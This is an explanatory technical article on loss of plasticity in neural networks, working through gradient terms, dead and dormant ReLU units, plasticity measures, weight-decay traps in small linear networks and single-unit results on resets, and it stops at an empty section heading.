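# Loss of plasticity when the training task changes: why gradients stay small and when a new task restarts learning

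## What makes a weight's gradient small, and what a new task changes

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a neural network's ability to learn new things as training goes on. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of targets. If the task then changes, engineers can start again from random weights or continue with the current ones. Continuing often works well, but sometimes the old network learns the new task more slowly than a fresh one would, or never does as well at it. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the effect in image classifiers and a simulated walking robot, and traced the first reports of it to psychology papers from around 2000.

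One family of explanations for loss of plasticity concerns gradients, which determine how far each weight moves in training. If they are tiny, the weights barely change. Gradients depend on the network's errors, so they are expected to be small at the end of the old task, when the network makes few errors. A network usually makes many errors when a new task begins, so small gradients at that point need explaining.

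### From loss to gradient

The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets, and it is zero when they match perfectly. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight alone increases, so moving the weight slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly does this for all weights at once, moving each by its gradient times a small constant called the learning rate. The gradient is usually an average over many examples or a small random batch of them.

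Hidden units sit between the input and the output. Each one multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and applies an activation function φ to the sum. It then passes the result on through an outgoing weight. A common choice of φ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope, φ′, is therefore 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one.

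One input x, one hidden unit and one output are enough to show where gradients come from. With incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, the output is a·φ(w·x). Let the error e be the output minus the target, and take ½e² as the loss. Now increase w by a very small amount d. The sum w·x changes by x·d. The unit's activity changes by φ′(w·x)·x·d, and the output by a times that. Since the slope of ½e² is e, the loss changes by e times the change in the output. Dividing by d gives the gradient of w. The outgoing weight a acts on the output directly, so its gradient is shorter:

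gradient of w = e · a · φ′(w·x) · x

gradient of a = e · φ(w·x)

In both lines, e is the error term. Everything else is a pathway term: the input, the unit's slope or activity, and the weight between the unit and the output. The target enters only through the error term, so if a task change alters only the targets, the error term jumps at the moment of the switch while every pathway term stays the same. If the task change alters the inputs, x changes, and the unit's activity and slope may change too.

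Larger networks keep this structure. The online textbook chapter *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, from Neural Networks and Deep Learning, shows that the gradient of any weight is the activity of the unit that feeds it, times a quantity calculated backward from the output by multiplying by each weight and each slope along the way. (Textbooks call this quantity an "error" too, although it already contains pathway terms.) If there are several routes from a weight to the output, the gradient is a sum of such products. As a rule of thumb, weights leading out of a barely active unit learn slowly, and so do weights leading into a unit on a flat stretch of its activation function.

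### The old optimum meets a new target

A ReLU unit with x = 2, w = 0.5 and a = 3 has a sum of 1, so its activity and slope are both 1 and its output is 3. If task A has the target 3, the error and both gradients are zero, and training has settled. When task B changes the target to 1, the error is 2 before any weight has moved. The gradient of w is then 2·3·1·2 = 12, and the gradient of a is 2·1 = 2. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the output from 3 to about 2.26 and the loss from 2 to about 0.8.

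The lower rows of the table keep the error at 2 and damage the pathway instead.

| State of the unit (x = 2) | Output | Target | Error | Gradient of w | Gradient of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, a = 3, task A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w = 0.5, a = 3, task B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| w = 0.5, a = 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| w = −0.5, a = 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| w = −0.5, a = 3, slope 0.01 below zero | −0.03 | −2.03 | 2 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

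With a = 0, the incoming weight w cannot move on the first step, but a can, and once a has moved, w has a gradient again. With w = −0.5, the sum is negative, so ReLU gives zero output and zero slope, and neither weight moves. Even a target of −2,000 would not change this, because each gradient is a product with a factor of zero. The last row replaces ReLU with a "leaky" version whose slope is 0.01 below zero, and there an error of 200 would bring the gradient of w back to 12. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* also notes in a footnote that a large enough error can offset a small slope. A larger error can therefore make up for a weak term that is small, but not for one that is exactly zero.

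Being at an optimum for the old task does not by itself keep gradients small on a new one. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that overall gradient size tends to be proportional to the training loss. When images are abruptly relabelled, gradients can surge enough to damage the network.

Gradients can stay small after a switch if the old weights already nearly solve the new task, because the error is then small and there is little to learn. This is not a loss of plasticity, but it can be mistaken for one when plasticity is judged by gradient size. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He and Liu, 2025) studies networks that choose the picture quality for streamed video. He and Liu point out that the gradient of the loss can vanish while a unit is fully active, so they differentiate the network's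 output instead. For the fitted unit above, the derivative of the output with respect to w is a·φ′(w·x)·x = 6 on both task A and task B, so it measures the pathway from w to the output separately from the error.

Gradients can also cancel across examples. Keep w = 0.5 and a = 3, and train on two inputs together: x = 1 with an error of 2, and x = 2 with an error of −1. The gradients of w are 6 and −6, and those of a are 1 and −1, so both averages are zero although both outputs are wrong. With this single unit, no small change to w or a would reduce the loss. A network with many units can stall in the same way even when a good solution exists. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a case, in which a ReLU network with all its outgoing weights at zero is trained to sort inputs into two classes. The errors on the two classes are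 equal and opposite, and each hidden unit has the same total activation on both classes, so the full gradient is exactly zero and the loss stays at the level of random guessing. Individual examples still have gradients, though, so training on small random batches might upset this balance.

The remaining possibility is a pathway term near zero. In another construction by Wang and colleagues, the outgoing weights are again zero, but the only errors fall on two inputs for which every hidden unit outputs zero, so no batch of any size changes any weight. On the same task, a wide enough network with random incoming weights very probably removes nearly all of the loss in one well-chosen step. The constructions are stylised, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that a network can have a clear, uncancelled error and no gradient at all.

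In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) provide the most direct evidence for networks trained in the ordinary way. They changed one pathway term and held the others fixed. They trained small networks on sequences of image tasks and compared an early point in each run with a point after learning had deteriorated. They then gave the late network the slopes its second-layer units had early on, with a correction to the output that kept all activities, weights and the loss unchanged at the moment of the swap. Accuracy on the next task rose by 21 to 76 percentage points across three settings. Giving the early network the deteriorated slopes lowered accuracy by 6 to 68 points, and in each comparison all ten runs moved in the same direction. In all six comparisons, rescaling the learning rate to match the difference in gradient size did worse than restoring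 the slopes. This suggests that learning depends on which units have slope on which inputs, as well as on the gradient's total size. The networks had no normalisation layers, which rescale activity in most modern designs, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Dead and dormant units

A unit is dead if its slope is zero on every input it receives. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) give a general proof that as long as this holds, the unit's incoming weights get no gradient from any batch of data, whatever the task, so gradient descent does not change them.

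A dead unit can come back if the distribution of its inputs shifts in a suitable direction, as Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. This may happen because the data change or because earlier layers are still learning. Weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, still moves a dead unit's weights because the pull does not depend on the unit's slope. On its own it may not revive the unit, because shrinking all the incoming weights by the same proportion leaves a negative weighted sum negative. In practice, researchers test for death on a finite sample and with a tolerance. Nakatsuka and Kubo count a unit as dead if its slope is below one millionth on every evaluation input, and they find that units can lose much of their slope without dying.

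Dormancy is a looser notion, and it concerns activity instead of slope. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who found such units multiplying in game-playing agents, give unit i in a layer of H units the score

sᵢ = (average of |hᵢ(x)| over inputs x) ÷ ((1/H) · Σₖ (average of |hₖ(x)| over inputs x))

where hᵢ(x) is the unit's activity on input x. The denominator is the layer's mean activity, so scores average 1 within a layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ, for which Sokar and colleagues used 0 in their first analyses and 0.1 in most later experiments. In a layer of four units with average activities of 2.0, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the mean is 1, and at τ = 0.1 only the last unit is dormant. That unit may be silent on most inputs and respond to a rare few. On those few its slope is 1 and it can still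 get a gradient.

For ReLU units and a threshold of zero, dead and dormant mean the same thing. In other cases, a unit can be one without the other. The S-shaped function tanh flattens out near 1 and −1, so a tanh unit can be highly active with almost no slope, while one with an output near zero is on the steepest part of the curve. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, found a mismatch of this kind in an agent that controls a simulated dog, whose network used normalisation and connections that bypass layers. Resetting a unit gives it new random incoming weights. When units were selected by activity score, the resets missed many with small gradients and hit many with large ones.

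Liu and colleagues propose a score of the same form as the dormancy score, but with gradient size in place of activity. They use the gradient of the loss, which still includes the error term. Dividing by the layer's average removes shrinkage that affects all units equally, but not shrinkage that affects some units more than others. Any such score also depends on which inputs are sampled, a weakness that He and Liu raise for dormancy in particular.

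Counting inactive units is a poor way to predict how well a whole network will learn. Wang and colleagues saved networks at many points during training on digit images with shuffled pixels, then tested how well different measures predicted which of two saved networks would improve more on a further task. Predictions based on the fraction of active units were correct for 35 to 39 percent of pairs, worse than guessing. When the same networks moved on to pictures of clothing, predictions based on that fraction were correct for 53 percent of pairs, and those based on the squared size of the gradient on the new task were correct for 96.5 percent. The gradient's high score is partly built in, because the clothing test measured improvement after a single step, which the gradient largely determines. But the gradient also depends on the error on the new task, which a count of active units doesn't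 measure.

### Measuring plasticity

Plasticity, as the word is used from here on, is how well training on new targets works from a network's current weights, compared with training from fresh random ones. The 2023 paper by Lyle and colleagues turns this into a number. They pause the main training, copy the network with its weights θ, and train the copies on randomly generated probe tasks for a fixed number of steps, 2,000 in their experiments. If ℓ is the loss on a probe task and θ′ the weights after that training, then

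P(θ) = b − (average of ℓ(θ′) over probe tasks)

where b is the loss of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the mean target. The loss of plasticity by time t is the change P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), which is negative if plasticity has fallen. The baseline drops out of the difference. If a fresh network brings the average probe loss down to 0.1 and the trained one only reaches 0.4, the change is −0.3 whatever b was.

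The probe targets are nearly arbitrary. They are the outputs of another random network, multiplied by 100,000 and put through a sine function, so earlier learning should help little. In real sequences of tasks, earlier learning often helps more. When Dohare and colleagues added image classes to a network five at a time, it at first did better than networks retrained from scratch on the same classes, but later fell behind. Comparing the network with retrained ones distinguishes lost plasticity from a task that has become harder.

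A low probe score does not identify why a network learns slowly, because small gradients are only one of several causes. In the 2023 experiments, learning curves on the probe tasks became shallower as training went on but did not level off at a higher loss, and networks often lost plasticity even when none of their units were saturated. Lyle and colleagues attribute much of this to a loss surface that had become sharper, with gradients from different examples pointing in conflicting directions.

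Wang and colleagues also measure plasticity by the proportion of the loss that a given number of training steps removes. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) measures how far the loss is from the lowest the network could reach, so a high loss caused by the network being too small doesn't count as lost plasticity. None of these definitions requires the loss of plasticity to be permanent. A network can enter a region where it learns poorly and later leave it, as the 2024 paper by Lyle and colleagues stresses.

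Loss of plasticity means that a network learns new examples poorly. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old examples after training on new ones. Either can happen without the other, and Joudaki and colleagues note that a network may keep its performance on past tasks while its ability to learn future ones declines.

"Plasticity" covers two abilities, lowering the loss on new training data and doing well on examples outside that data. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) calls them trainability and generalisability, and warns that the terminology is often mixed. A network's weights may keep updating, and its training loss may fall, while its performance on unseen examples barely improves. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) gives the example of warm-starting, where a network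 that begins from weights trained on earlier data can end up doing worse on unseen inputs. The size of a gradient bears most directly on trainability, so what follows is mainly about trainability. To explain slow learning after a task change, we need to know which term of the gradient was small and whether the new task changed it.

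## A network of two weights: how low output and low gradient sustain each other

Without its activation function, the single-unit network above becomes f(x) = a·w·x. The hidden unit has a slope of 1 on every input, so it can never die. The network's gradients can still become tiny, because each weight is a factor in the other's gradient.

Whatever values a and w take, the network computes a straight line through the origin with slope aw. Let the target be another such line, with slope s, and scale the inputs so that x² averages 1. The average loss is then ½(s − aw)². Training is easiest to follow as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move smoothly. One unit of time stands for 1/η steps at learning rate η, so 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The weights change at these rates:

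rate of a = w · (s − aw)

rate of w = a · (s − aw)

The factor in brackets is the error term with its sign reversed, and the factor in front of it is the other weight. Suppose both weights are 0.01 and s = 1. The output slope is 0.0001, so nearly the whole error remains, yet each weight moves at a speed of only about 0.01. The output and the gradients are both low because the weights are small. Either can rise only if the weights grow, which they do slowly while they are small.

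### How long it takes to leave zero

If a = w at the start, both rates are the same and the weights stay equal. Write u for the product aw. Its rate is a times the rate of w plus w times the rate of a, which comes to (a² + w²)(s − u), or 2u(s − u) when the weights are equal. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, integrate this equation to find how long u takes to get from a starting value u₀ to any later value. For half the target, u = s/2, their formula gives

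t = (1/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

The table applies it to two weights that both start at 0.01, so u₀ = 0.0001. The last column adds a third weight, also starting at 0.01.

| Target slope s | Time to half the target, two weights | Time to half the target, three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 980 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 10 |

For two weights, a tenfold stronger signal cuts the learning time roughly eightfold. Only the error differs between rows, so a large error shortens the wait, but the small starting weights cause it. With three weights, each weight's growth rate has the product of the other two as a factor, and that product is only 0.0001 at the start. If all three equal w, each grows at the rate w²(s − w³), and learning takes about 1/(s·w₀) for a starting value w₀. The loss barely changes for most of that time and then falls abruptly.

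These times assume the same learning rate for every target. Saxe and colleagues also estimate the best learning rate, which for two weights is proportional to 1/s because the loss curves more steeply around a stronger target. Retuning the learning rate for each task would therefore cancel the factor 1/s in the formula, leaving only the logarithm. In this model, a strong new signal speeds up learning mainly because the fixed learning rate was lower than it could have been.

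The same equations describe much wider linear networks. Saxe and colleagues split a task into separate patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and the starting weights line up with the patterns, each pattern has its own a and w, and the network learns it independently of the others. Their predicted curves came reasonably close to simulations of a linear network and a tanh network, both started from small random weights. They warn that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

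### Signal against weight decay

So far zero is only a slow place to start, because even very small weights eventually grow. Weight decay can change this. It adds (λ/2)(a² + w²) to the loss, where λ is its strength, and so adds −λa to the rate of a and −λw to the rate of w. Close to zero the product aw is negligible, and adding the two rates gives

rate of (a + w) = (s − λ) · (a + w)

For a positive target slope s, small equal weights grow if s is greater than λ and shrink if s is less than λ. With λ = 0.01, the network can learn a slope of 0.1 from any positive starting weights, but it cannot learn a slope of 0.005 no matter how long it trains.

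Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove a general version for linear networks with one hidden layer of any width and a single output. They measure signal strength by the average product of input and target, which is s in the example. Setting all weights to zero is the best solution exactly when the square of the signal strength is at most the product of the two layers' decay strengths. If the signal is stronger, zero is a saddle, where the gradient vanishes but the loss decreases in some direction.

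A third weight makes the competition depend on how large the weights already are. Three equal weights of size w now change at the rate w²(s − w³) − λw, so near zero they grow only if

w · s > λ

In the two-weight network, the signal and the decay are both proportional to the weights, so whichever is stronger is stronger at every scale. With three weights, the signal is proportional to w² and the decay to w, so the decay is always stronger close enough to zero. Zero is then a true local minimum, meaning that any small move away from it raises the loss. Ziyin and colleagues prove this for linear networks with two or more hidden layers, for any positive weight decay and any signal strength. For three weights, they estimate the width of the trap to be about λ/s, which agrees with the inequality above.

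Suppose λ = 0.01 and all three weights have shrunk to 0.005. If the new target slope is 1, w·s is 0.005, which is less than λ, so the weights keep shrinking and learning never restarts. If the new slope is 10, w·s is 0.05, so the weights grow, and their product reaches half the target after about 22 units of time. At this λ, three weights decay to zero from any starting point if the target slope is below about 0.056, whereas two weights can sustain a nonzero slope for any target above 0.01.

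Ziyin and colleagues tested for the trap in nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. On synthetic tasks with a weak signal, both ReLU and tanh networks stayed at the all-zero solution, while linear regression found a better one. Standard random initialisation had given the networks weights small enough to lie inside the trap, so they failed without having lost plasticity. But a trained network could also end up there if its targets stay near zero for a long time, as they can in games that rarely give a reward.

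### When the target changes sign

Suppose the two-weight network trains without weight decay until it reaches the old optimum, s = 1. If the weights started equal, both are now 1. These large weights speed up learning if the new task requires a slope of 2. The output slope rises from 1 to 1.5 in 0.27 units of time, while a fresh network with starting weights of 0.01 takes 2.7 units to reach 1.5.

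If the new target is −1 instead, learning starts quickly but then stalls. At the switch, the error is 2 and both weights are 1, so each weight falls at a rate of 2. The weights stay equal, so their product is a square and can't be negative. The closest it can get to −1 is zero, and gradient flow moves it towards that value. After five units of time, both weights are about 0.005, the error is still about 1, and the gradients are about as small as the weights. The loss has fallen from 2 to about ½ and won't go below ½.

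In this case, the small gradients come from the new task rather than the old one. The new task's large error drives the pathway terms towards zero, and a stronger reversal does this faster.

When both weights are zero, the network is at a saddle again. The loss would fall if one weight became positive and the other negative, because both a = 1, w = −1 and a = −1, w = 1 solve the task. The line a = w is the boundary between these two solutions, and weights exactly on it don't tend towards either. Training on random batches does not move the weights off this line, because every batch changes both by the same amount. Joudaki and colleagues describe a related trap for whole units that have become copies of each other.

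Braun, Dominé and colleagues prove in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* that wider linear networks with one hidden layer also fail at reversal if their two layers are exactly balanced, the matrix version of a² = w². In their simulations, the networks eventually learned the reversed task because tiny numerical errors pushed the weights off the watershed, but learning slowed drastically near the saddle. A linear network without a hidden layer did not slow down in this way. Its single weight changes at the rate s − w, which is not multiplied by another weight, so it covers half the distance to any new target in about 0.7 units of time.

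Reversing only part of a task can also slow learning. Braun and colleagues trained a network to link eight living things, arranged in a family tree, to their features. They then swapped two neighbours in the tree, such as the two fish. Most of the targets stayed the same, but the pattern that distinguished the two fish changed sign, and learning slowed drastically. When they instead replaced all the features with a new set based on colour, the network learned about as fast as one with random weights of similar size. The smaller change slowed learning more because it reversed a pattern that the network already used.

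### Imbalance as the way out

Weights that start with unequal magnitudes are not on the watershed. In gradient flow without weight decay, a² and w² both change at the rate 2aw(s − aw), so a² − w² stays constant. This conserved quantity, noted by Saxe and colleagues, determines how a reversal goes. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) show that reversal always succeeds in networks whose layers have a fixed non-zero difference of this kind, because their path misses the saddle.

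The time the network takes to learn the new task depends on the size of the imbalance. Suppose the weights start at a = 0.011 and w = 0.009, so that a² − w² is 0.00004. This quantity equals (a + w)(a − w) and stays constant during training, so as the network learns s = 1 and a + w grows to 2, the gap a − w shrinks to 0.00002. When the target changes to −1, the sum falls towards zero and the gap grows exponentially at a rate close to 1. The output slope reaches −0.5 after 11.2 units of time. Training directly on −1 from the same starting weights takes about 7, so the first task has reduced plasticity to some extent even without weight decay.

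Weight decay makes this much worse. It takes 2λa² from the rate of a² and 2λw² from the rate of w², so the imbalance is no longer constant and shrinks as

a² − w² = (starting imbalance) · exp(−2λT)

during a first task of length T. The old task's loss shows no sign of this, because the product aw hardly moves. Ziyin and colleagues prove the corresponding result about the endpoint: with equal decay on both layers, every hidden unit at the best solution has incoming and outgoing weights of the same overall size. Weight decay therefore steers a network towards exactly the balance that makes reversal fail.

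After the switch, the gap has to grow back, and near the saddle it grows at the rate |s| − λ. The extra delay is therefore about

2λT / (|s| − λ)

With λ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the first task shrinks the imbalance by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. The extra delay is about 20 units of time for a new slope of −1 and about 2 for a slope of −10. The next table gives the total time to reach half the new target.

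| Weights at the start of the new task | New target −1 | New target −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh (0.011 and 0.009) | 7 | 0.8 |
| After learning s = 1, no weight decay | 11 | 1.3 |
| After learning s = 1 for T = 1,000 with λ = 0.01 | 32 | 3.3 |

A stronger new signal makes the old network learn about ten times faster, but it does the same for the fresh one. The old network still takes between four and five times as long as the fresh one in the first column and about four times as long in the second, so the stronger signal barely restores plasticity. However, it can shorten the delay enough for the old network to learn a task before the task ends. If each task lasts 10 units of time, a network with a delay of 2 will learn it, but one with a delay of 20 will not.

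With three weights and weight decay, the same history can end in permanent failure. Three nearly equal weights that have learned s = 1 also fall together when the target becomes −1. One of them can change sign while the others are still large only if the imbalance is big enough, and after the long first task above it is far too small. All three weights therefore enter the trap around zero and stay there. Changing the new slope from −1 to −10 makes the trap ten times narrower, but the weights still fall into it. A strong signal can pull three small weights out of the trap, as in the earlier example, if the target output has the sign they already produce, but a strong signal of the opposite sign pushes them further in.

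### Why deep linear networks can still keep their plasticity

These calculations seem to conflict with an experiment by Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2025), who report in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. They took a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits small enough for a linear network to fit any labelling of it, and gave the images new random labels every 100 passes through the data. Linear networks with 1 to 16 layers kept their ability to learn new labels, and some extra depth let them improve from task to task. ReLU networks did much better on the first few tasks, but at every depth they eventually did worse than the linear network of the same depth.

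In *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that a network in which each input has its own chain of weights leading to its own output converges on every task in a sequence under the same conditions as on a single task. The two-weight network is the smallest interesting example. The proof first argues that two weights in a chain that start with different values never become equal under gradient descent, so they are never both zero. If only one weight is zero, the others still give it a gradient, and the product of the weights moves away from zero at the next step.

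The assumption of unequal weights, which is meant to rule out the exactly balanced case, should be that the weights differ in absolute value. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are unequal, yet both shrink towards zero if the target is 1. Random starting weights almost never have exactly the same absolute value. Ordinary initialisation may even provide a helpful imbalance, since Dominé and colleagues show that in very wide networks a common scheme comes close to the fixed difference between layers that lets reversal succeed.

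The gap a − w is never zero, but it can be extremely small. After the long first task with weight decay, it is about 0.00000000000004, and the network still eventually learns the slope of −1, as the theorem suggests. The theorem addresses whether the network learns the new slope given enough steps, but does not limit how long this takes. The experiment measured performance at the end of each task, so it would not show a moderate delay early in the task.

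The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on a loss without weight decay. With one hidden layer, adding weight decay lengthens the delay, but zero remains a saddle point if the signal is strong enough. With two or more hidden layers, weight decay makes zero a local minimum. The proof then fails because it relies on a remaining non-zero weight, and weight decay shrinks that weight too. Weight decay is therefore the reason depth can harm plasticity in the three-weight example but not in the theorem.

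The choice of tasks probably matters too. Because new random labels are rarely the exact opposite of the old ones, the network can learn some of the patterns in them by building on weights that are already large. The product of two weights changes at the rate (a² + w²)(s − aw), so larger weights speed up learning as long as the product does not have to change sign. Lewandowski and colleagues point to this kind of acceleration in deep linear networks, and it would explain why some of their networks improved over the sequence of tasks.

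Linear networks may also slow down in other ways. *SingularClip* (2026) analyses a two-layer linear network whose overall weight size is held constant, as normalisation would do, and aims to show that the network takes longer to learn a new task when its weights are more uneven. In an uneven network, some patterns have strong weights and others weak ones, so a new task that depends on the weak ones is delayed in the same way as in the two-weight network near zero. Holding the overall size constant does not prevent this, because the weights for one pattern can grow while those for another shrink. Lewandowski and colleagues mention a further case, in which an early defect in one half of a deep linear network has lasting effects because the other half takes over its function. They distinguish this from their own result, which concerns networks that train as a whole.

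For the random-label tasks, Lewandowski and colleagues' comparison is still strong evidence about ReLU networks. The linear and ReLU networks both multiply weights along each path, so in both, the size of one weight limits how fast another can change. But only the ReLU networks lost plasticity. The researchers conclude that the loss comes from combining this multiplication with nonlinear units, whose slopes can change during training.

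## One ReLU unit asked for the opposite of what it learned

A single ReLU unit can stall after a task change even without weight decay or a second weight. Suppose the unit outputs max(0, wx) and the only inputs are x = 1 and x = −1. Training on the target max(0, x) brings w to 1. The new target is max(0, −x), which is 0 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1, so w = −1 would fit it exactly.

At the switch, the unit is wrong on both inputs. On x = 1 its output is 1 and should be 0. On x = −1 its output is 0 and should be 1, but the weighted sum there is −1, so the slope is zero and the error adds nothing to the gradient. For any positive w, the average squared error is

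loss = ½w² + ½

The factors of ½ come from averaging over two inputs; the squared error itself has none, to match the theorems below. The gradient is w, so each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, w is below 0.01 after 500 steps and the loss is close to 0.5, the same as for a constant output of zero.

A stronger signal does not help. If the new target is a hundred times larger, the error on x = −1 is 100 instead of 1, but it is still multiplied by zero in the gradient, so the weight follows exactly the same path. The loss settles near 5,000.

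A larger step helps because it can carry w past zero, where the loss is ½(1 + w)² and slopes down to the solution at −1. With η = 1.5, the first step takes w from 1 to −0.5, and later steps converge on −1. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can do the same at an ordinary learning rate. With η = 0.01 and 90 percent of each step carried over, w passes zero on the 24th step. If w lands exactly on zero, the outcome depends on the slope the software assigns to ReLU there. A slope of zero leaves the unit stuck, while *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020) notes that a positive slope produces a useful gradient.

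Most real units also have a bias b, a trainable constant added to the weighted sum, and with a bias the same large step harms the unit. Suppose w = 1 and b = 0 at the switch. On x = 1 the sum is w + b, and training on the new task lowers w and b equally to bring it to zero. On x = −1 the sum is b − w, which stays at −1 because the equal changes cancel. Small steps leave the unit near w = 0.5 and b = −0.5. A step with η = 0.75 gives w = 0.25 and b = −0.75, so the sum is −0.5 on x = 1 and −1 on x = −1, and the unit is dead.

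### A target chosen to defeat the unit

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) show in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* that a bias makes a ReLU unit much harder to train in general. They fix the target before drawing the starting weights at random. Farias and Jozefiak (2024) reverse this order in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* by letting an adversary see the starting weights w₀ and then pick the target. This represents a change of task after training has settled at w₀.

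The unit receives d inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, plus a constant input of 1 whose weight acts as the bias. It outputs max(0, w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. The target is the output of another such unit, max(0, v·x), and the loss L(w) is the average squared difference between the two outputs. Regret is the loss minus the best achievable loss, which is zero at w = v, so the average regret over T steps equals the average loss.

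Suppose the bias in w₀ is zero or negative. The adversary chooses v by reversing the sign of every weight in w₀ except the bias, and gives v a bias lower than minus the bias of w₀. Farias and Jozefiak prove that, for any step size below 1/(2(d + 1)) and any weight decay strength below 2d, the average regret never falls below L(0), so the unit never does better than a constant output of zero.

The proof follows the two-input example. Wherever w₀·x is zero or positive, v·x is negative, so the trained unit and the target are never active on the same input. On every input where the trained unit is active, the target is zero and the error is simply the unit's own output. The gradient therefore contains no information about v. Now take any input y on which the target is active. The trained unit's sum on y starts out negative, and each step keeps it negative:

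new sum on y ≤ c · (old sum on y), with c between 0 and 1

Weight decay shrinks c but, within the stated limits, cannot make it negative, so the unit's active region stays separate from the target's. The loss is therefore the average squared output plus the average squared target, and the second term equals L(0). Multiplying v by 100 doesn't change the target's active region, so here too the weights follow the same path while L(0) rises 10,000-fold.

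Farias and Jozefiak conclude that weight decay is not enough to restore plasticity. Their theorem shows this for one unit, but in their experiments with whole networks, weight decay often prevented much of the loss of plasticity.

### What a reset changes

Their second theorem adds an idealised reset. Whenever the unit's mean output is at or below a small threshold δ, it gets new weights from the original random distribution. (The printed pseudocode has the two branches the wrong way round, but the definition and the proof agree.) The expected average regret is then at most of the order of

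d² · ln T / T

which goes to zero as training continues. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps, ln T / T falls by a factor of 500.

Resets work because the adversary can't see the new weights. With probability one half, the new weights point into the same half of the space as the target, and the loss then starts below L(0) by a fixed margin. Small enough steps never raise the loss, and a nearly silent unit can't have a loss that low, so no further reset occurs. Even if the adversary forces the first reset, the expected number of resets is at most two.

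The theorem assumes that the designer knows roughly how large the target's weights are, because the fresh weights must have a matching length. For a target of length 1 with no bias, δ has to be below about 0.00000004, and the bound contains the factor 1/δ¹², which exceeds 10⁸⁸. The theorem therefore shows that resets eventually succeed where gradient descent alone does not, but its bound is too large to be a useful estimate of how many steps this takes.

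### How close real task changes come to the worst case

With normally distributed inputs, the two active regions are completely separate only if v points exactly opposite to w₀, apart from the bias. Any tilt makes them overlap, and on the shared inputs the target does affect the gradient. Without biases, and with a target of length 1, the angle θ between w and v changes under gradient flow at

rate of θ = −(π − θ) · sin θ / (π · |w|)

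where |w| is the length of w. The angle always shrinks unless it is exactly 180 degrees, and it shrinks faster as w gets shorter. Suppose that w₀ also has length 1 and lies at 170 degrees to v, so that the two are active together on about 3 percent of inputs. The new task first shrinks w, which makes it easier to turn, and the angle falls below 90 degrees after about 3 units of time. From 179 degrees this takes about 5.

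A trainable bias blocks this escape. The bias falls while w shrinks, and after about 3 units of time the unit is active on only 7 percent of inputs. The target is active on almost none of those. By then the angle has changed by less than one degree. So a unit with a bias can fail even when the target is only nearly opposite to what it learned.

Unrelated tasks interfere much less with learning. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so two units with such weights and no biases would both be active on about a quarter of all inputs. If the target does not depend on the starting weights, a theorem by Vardi and colleagues guarantees fast convergence with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension d grows. But the theorem requires random starting weights of a suitable length and a bias of zero, and a unit trained on an old task may meet neither condition.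 Real data sets are also finite, so a unit can output zero on every example that matters without its weights pointing in exactly the wrong direction.

The theorem of Farias and Jozefiak also concerns a single unit that must learn the whole task. In a wider network, other units may be active on inputs where this one outputs zero, and the network can learn the new target through them. The network as a whole has trouble learning the new target for this reason only if too few units are active on the inputs where the errors occur.

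Many changes outside the laboratory are also gradual. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, replaced the abrupt switches in four benchmarks with a series of small steps and found that networks kept their plasticity for longer. Their partial explanation is that if each step shifts the loss surface only slightly, the weights stay in the basin around the old solution, and gradient descent can follow that solution as it moves.

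Whether a ReLU unit can follow a gradual change depends on the intermediate tasks. If the target's weights rotate slowly from v to −v, the unit can stay active on most of the same inputs as the target and rotate with it. If the old target instead fades out while the new one fades in, the two-input unit follows the old target down to w = 0 and gets stuck there, as it did after the abrupt switch.

### When the unit is silent on everything

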